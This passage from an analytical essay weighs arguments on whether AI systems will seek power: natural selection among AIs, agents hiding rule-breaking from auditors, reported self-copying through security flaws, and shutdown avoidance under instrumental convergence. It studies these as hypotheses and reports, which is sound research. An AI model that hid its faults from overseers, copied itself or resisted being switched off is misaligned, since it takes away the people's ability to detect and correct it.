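On this reading, however, the argument no longer counts against the orthogonality thesis. If values depend on a mind's origin, two equally capable minds with different origins could want very different things. Heylighen himself says that human-like reasoning doesn't imply a human-like desire for power, which separates intelligence from goals much as Bostrom does.

His account of what models learn from text is also one-sided. He expects them to absorb human decency because published writing mostly condemns murder and theft. But he also describes human history as full of coups, poisonings and struggles for power, and people have written a lot about those too. A model that learns decency from books could also learn ambition from them. Authors' disapproval and later training may make ambition rarer in models, but that conclusion rests on how models are trained, not on the fact that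 they never had to survive.

### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) rejects the premise that machines escape natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies adapt models to different tasks, build new models from old ones and imitate their most successful rivals. An AI generation could last minutes, so selection could change AI systems much faster than it changes animals.

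He illustrates the selfishness of evolved creatures with lions that kill rivals' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their chicks. A list of animals chosen for their selfishness is no better as evidence than a list chosen for kindness. But his argument doesn't need the list, because it rests on a mechanism. The Price equation, which he cites, describes how selection changes a trait in any population. If copying is accurate, it reduces to

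change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The equation applies to software as well as to lions, but it doesn't imply that any particular trait will spread. Selfishness, for example, spreads only where selfish variants leave more copies than others.

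Suppose that 1 percent of AI agents are initially willing to break rules. These agents earn their owners more money, so companies make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of a law-abiding agent. Auditors catch and delete some of the rule-breakers before anyone copies them.

| Share of rule-breakers that auditors catch | Copies for each law-abiding copy | Rule-breakers after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
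| 0% | 1.2 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1.08 | 96% |
| 1 in 6 | 1 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.02% |

A small change in the auditors' success rate decides which kind of agent takes over. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken oversight, putting companies in the upper rows. Whether he is right depends on markets and regulators, and evidence from lions can't help settle it.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in the biologist's sense, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense. An AI that puts a person out of work can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. So even if his argument succeeds, it gives reason to expect harmful behaviour but not a motive to dominate. Likewise, behaviour can be altruistic in the biological sense without a prosocial drive.

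Ilya Sutskever, whose remarks on empathy encouraged the hopeful inference, once made a prediction similar to Hendrycks's. In an interview quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, he said that if people program advanced AI badly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. This is compatible with his remarks on empathy, which concern how brains predict other people rather than how machines compete.

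### Domesticated and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders chose many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people often dies without offspring. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which systems to copy, selection favours what those people want. The results could still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI for killing, just as some breeders produced fighting dogs.

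Domestic animals are a filtered sample as well. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild mammals that people might have domesticated, of which they succeeded with only 14. Bad temper was one of the obstacles, and zebras, for example, are notorious biters. Dogs and sheep therefore show what breeding does to species that take to it, and nobody knows whether AI systems are more like those species or more like zebras.

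Market competition could also weaken the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The comparison works only for failures that customers can see, because an AI system that conceals its faults would keep its customers.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, and object that such deception presupposes selfishness. Their objection works for an AI that schemes, but selection can produce deception without any intention to deceive. Many birds throw out eggs that look wrong, which favours cuckoos whose eggs match the birds' own. Auditors could similarly delete only the rule-breakers they recognise and leave the rest to multiply. Boudry and Friederich reply that designers would notice and correct a gradual build-up of selfishness. Engineers, unlike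 host birds, can plan ahead, so this is a fair reply if they can detect the problem.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry doubt that they always can. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with his domesticated and feral cases. He argued that the danger was further off than the three had suggested, and they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding itself can go wrong. Breeders can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. For example, if a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

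Müller and colleagues also cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit instructions, and of systems that did so by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They don't think this is evolution yet, but they think it could lead to evolution. The two sides agree that uncontrolled copying is dangerous, as does Heylighen, who warns that self-copying agents might compete with people for electricity.

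This agreement doesn't rely on treating animals as typical minds, because it concerns a population that would meet the conditions of natural selection. But Boudry and Friederich list dominance alongside survival among the traits such selection would produce. Selection among copies reliably favours getting copied, which a computer virus can do without dominating anything. It favours dominance only where controlling others produces more copies than avoiding or cooperating with them.

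### Selection for intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, accepts that a highly intelligent machine devoted to paperclips could exist and that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but denies that such a machine would win a long competition. As its understanding of physics changed, the machine would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. A rival that wanted resources and intelligence for their own sake would not have this extra work. The essay concludes that selection turns means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, into ends, and that the strongest of these ends is greater intelligence.

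The paperclip machine could avoid most of this disadvantage by gathering resources first and making paperclips after its rivals were gone. The essay grants that a machine might win outright this way, and calls this the strongest objection to its view. It replies that the winner would still need intelligence to guard against new threats. But the winner could stay intelligent without giving up its goal of making paperclips.

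The essay also cites human history as a reason to expect a machine's goals to broaden as its intelligence grows, since human curiosity about the next valley grew into cosmology. This evidence has the same flaw as the evidence from human kindness. Only a species whose curiosity had broadened this way could write essays on cosmology and AI, so its members would find such broadening in their own past however rarely it happens. A commenter gave ants as a useful counterexample, since they have been enormously successful with little intelligence. The reply that ants aren't competing to control the distant future is true, but it restricts the claim to contests that only intelligent agents can enter.

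### Instrumental convergence

Another argument for expecting machines to seek power doesn't rely on evolved minds. Whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it by staying in operation and having more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it under the name instrumental convergence. A robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The robot need not have competed with other robots or inherited a fear of death, so *The Selfish Machine* sets this argument aside as a separate question.

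A simple calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which keeps nine others within reach. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to come first, so staying on is better for 90 percent of goals. If staying on keeps 99 outcomes within reach, the figure is 99 percent. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

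The objection about biased samples doesn't apply to the calculation, but the problem of measure does, because the calculation treats every ranking as equally likely. Developers don't pick goals at random. If training made 95 percent of systems rank shutting down on request above every other outcome, and left the others with random goals, only 4.5 percent of all systems would do better by staying on. Omohundro allowed for this, saying that AIs will have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". The argument therefore depends on how well developers can control their systems' goals, and on whether those systems pursue goals consistently enough to plan for obstacles.

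It also predicts behavior unlike an animal's urge to dominate, because an agent that values its survival only as a means would accept being switched off if a replacement would do the job better. Such an agent would help people only while doing so served its goals, so the same reasoning can lead to cooperation or conquest, depending on how much power each side has.

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence because of the frame problem. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs and much else, and work out how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but introduces the problem of rust. He concludes that no computer could finish the task.

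This shows that a perfect plan is impossible, but a machine could gain a great deal of power with an imperfect one. Heylighen's example of an impossible search is chess, which he estimates has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 after examining only a tiny fraction of them. Its only goal was to win, yet it tried to capture pieces and protect its own, because having more pieces usually helps. Chess has fixed rules, and Heylighen may be right that a machine with one rigid goal would cope badly with the real world. But people cope by using rules of thumb, and many of them pursue money without first listing every problem it might solve.
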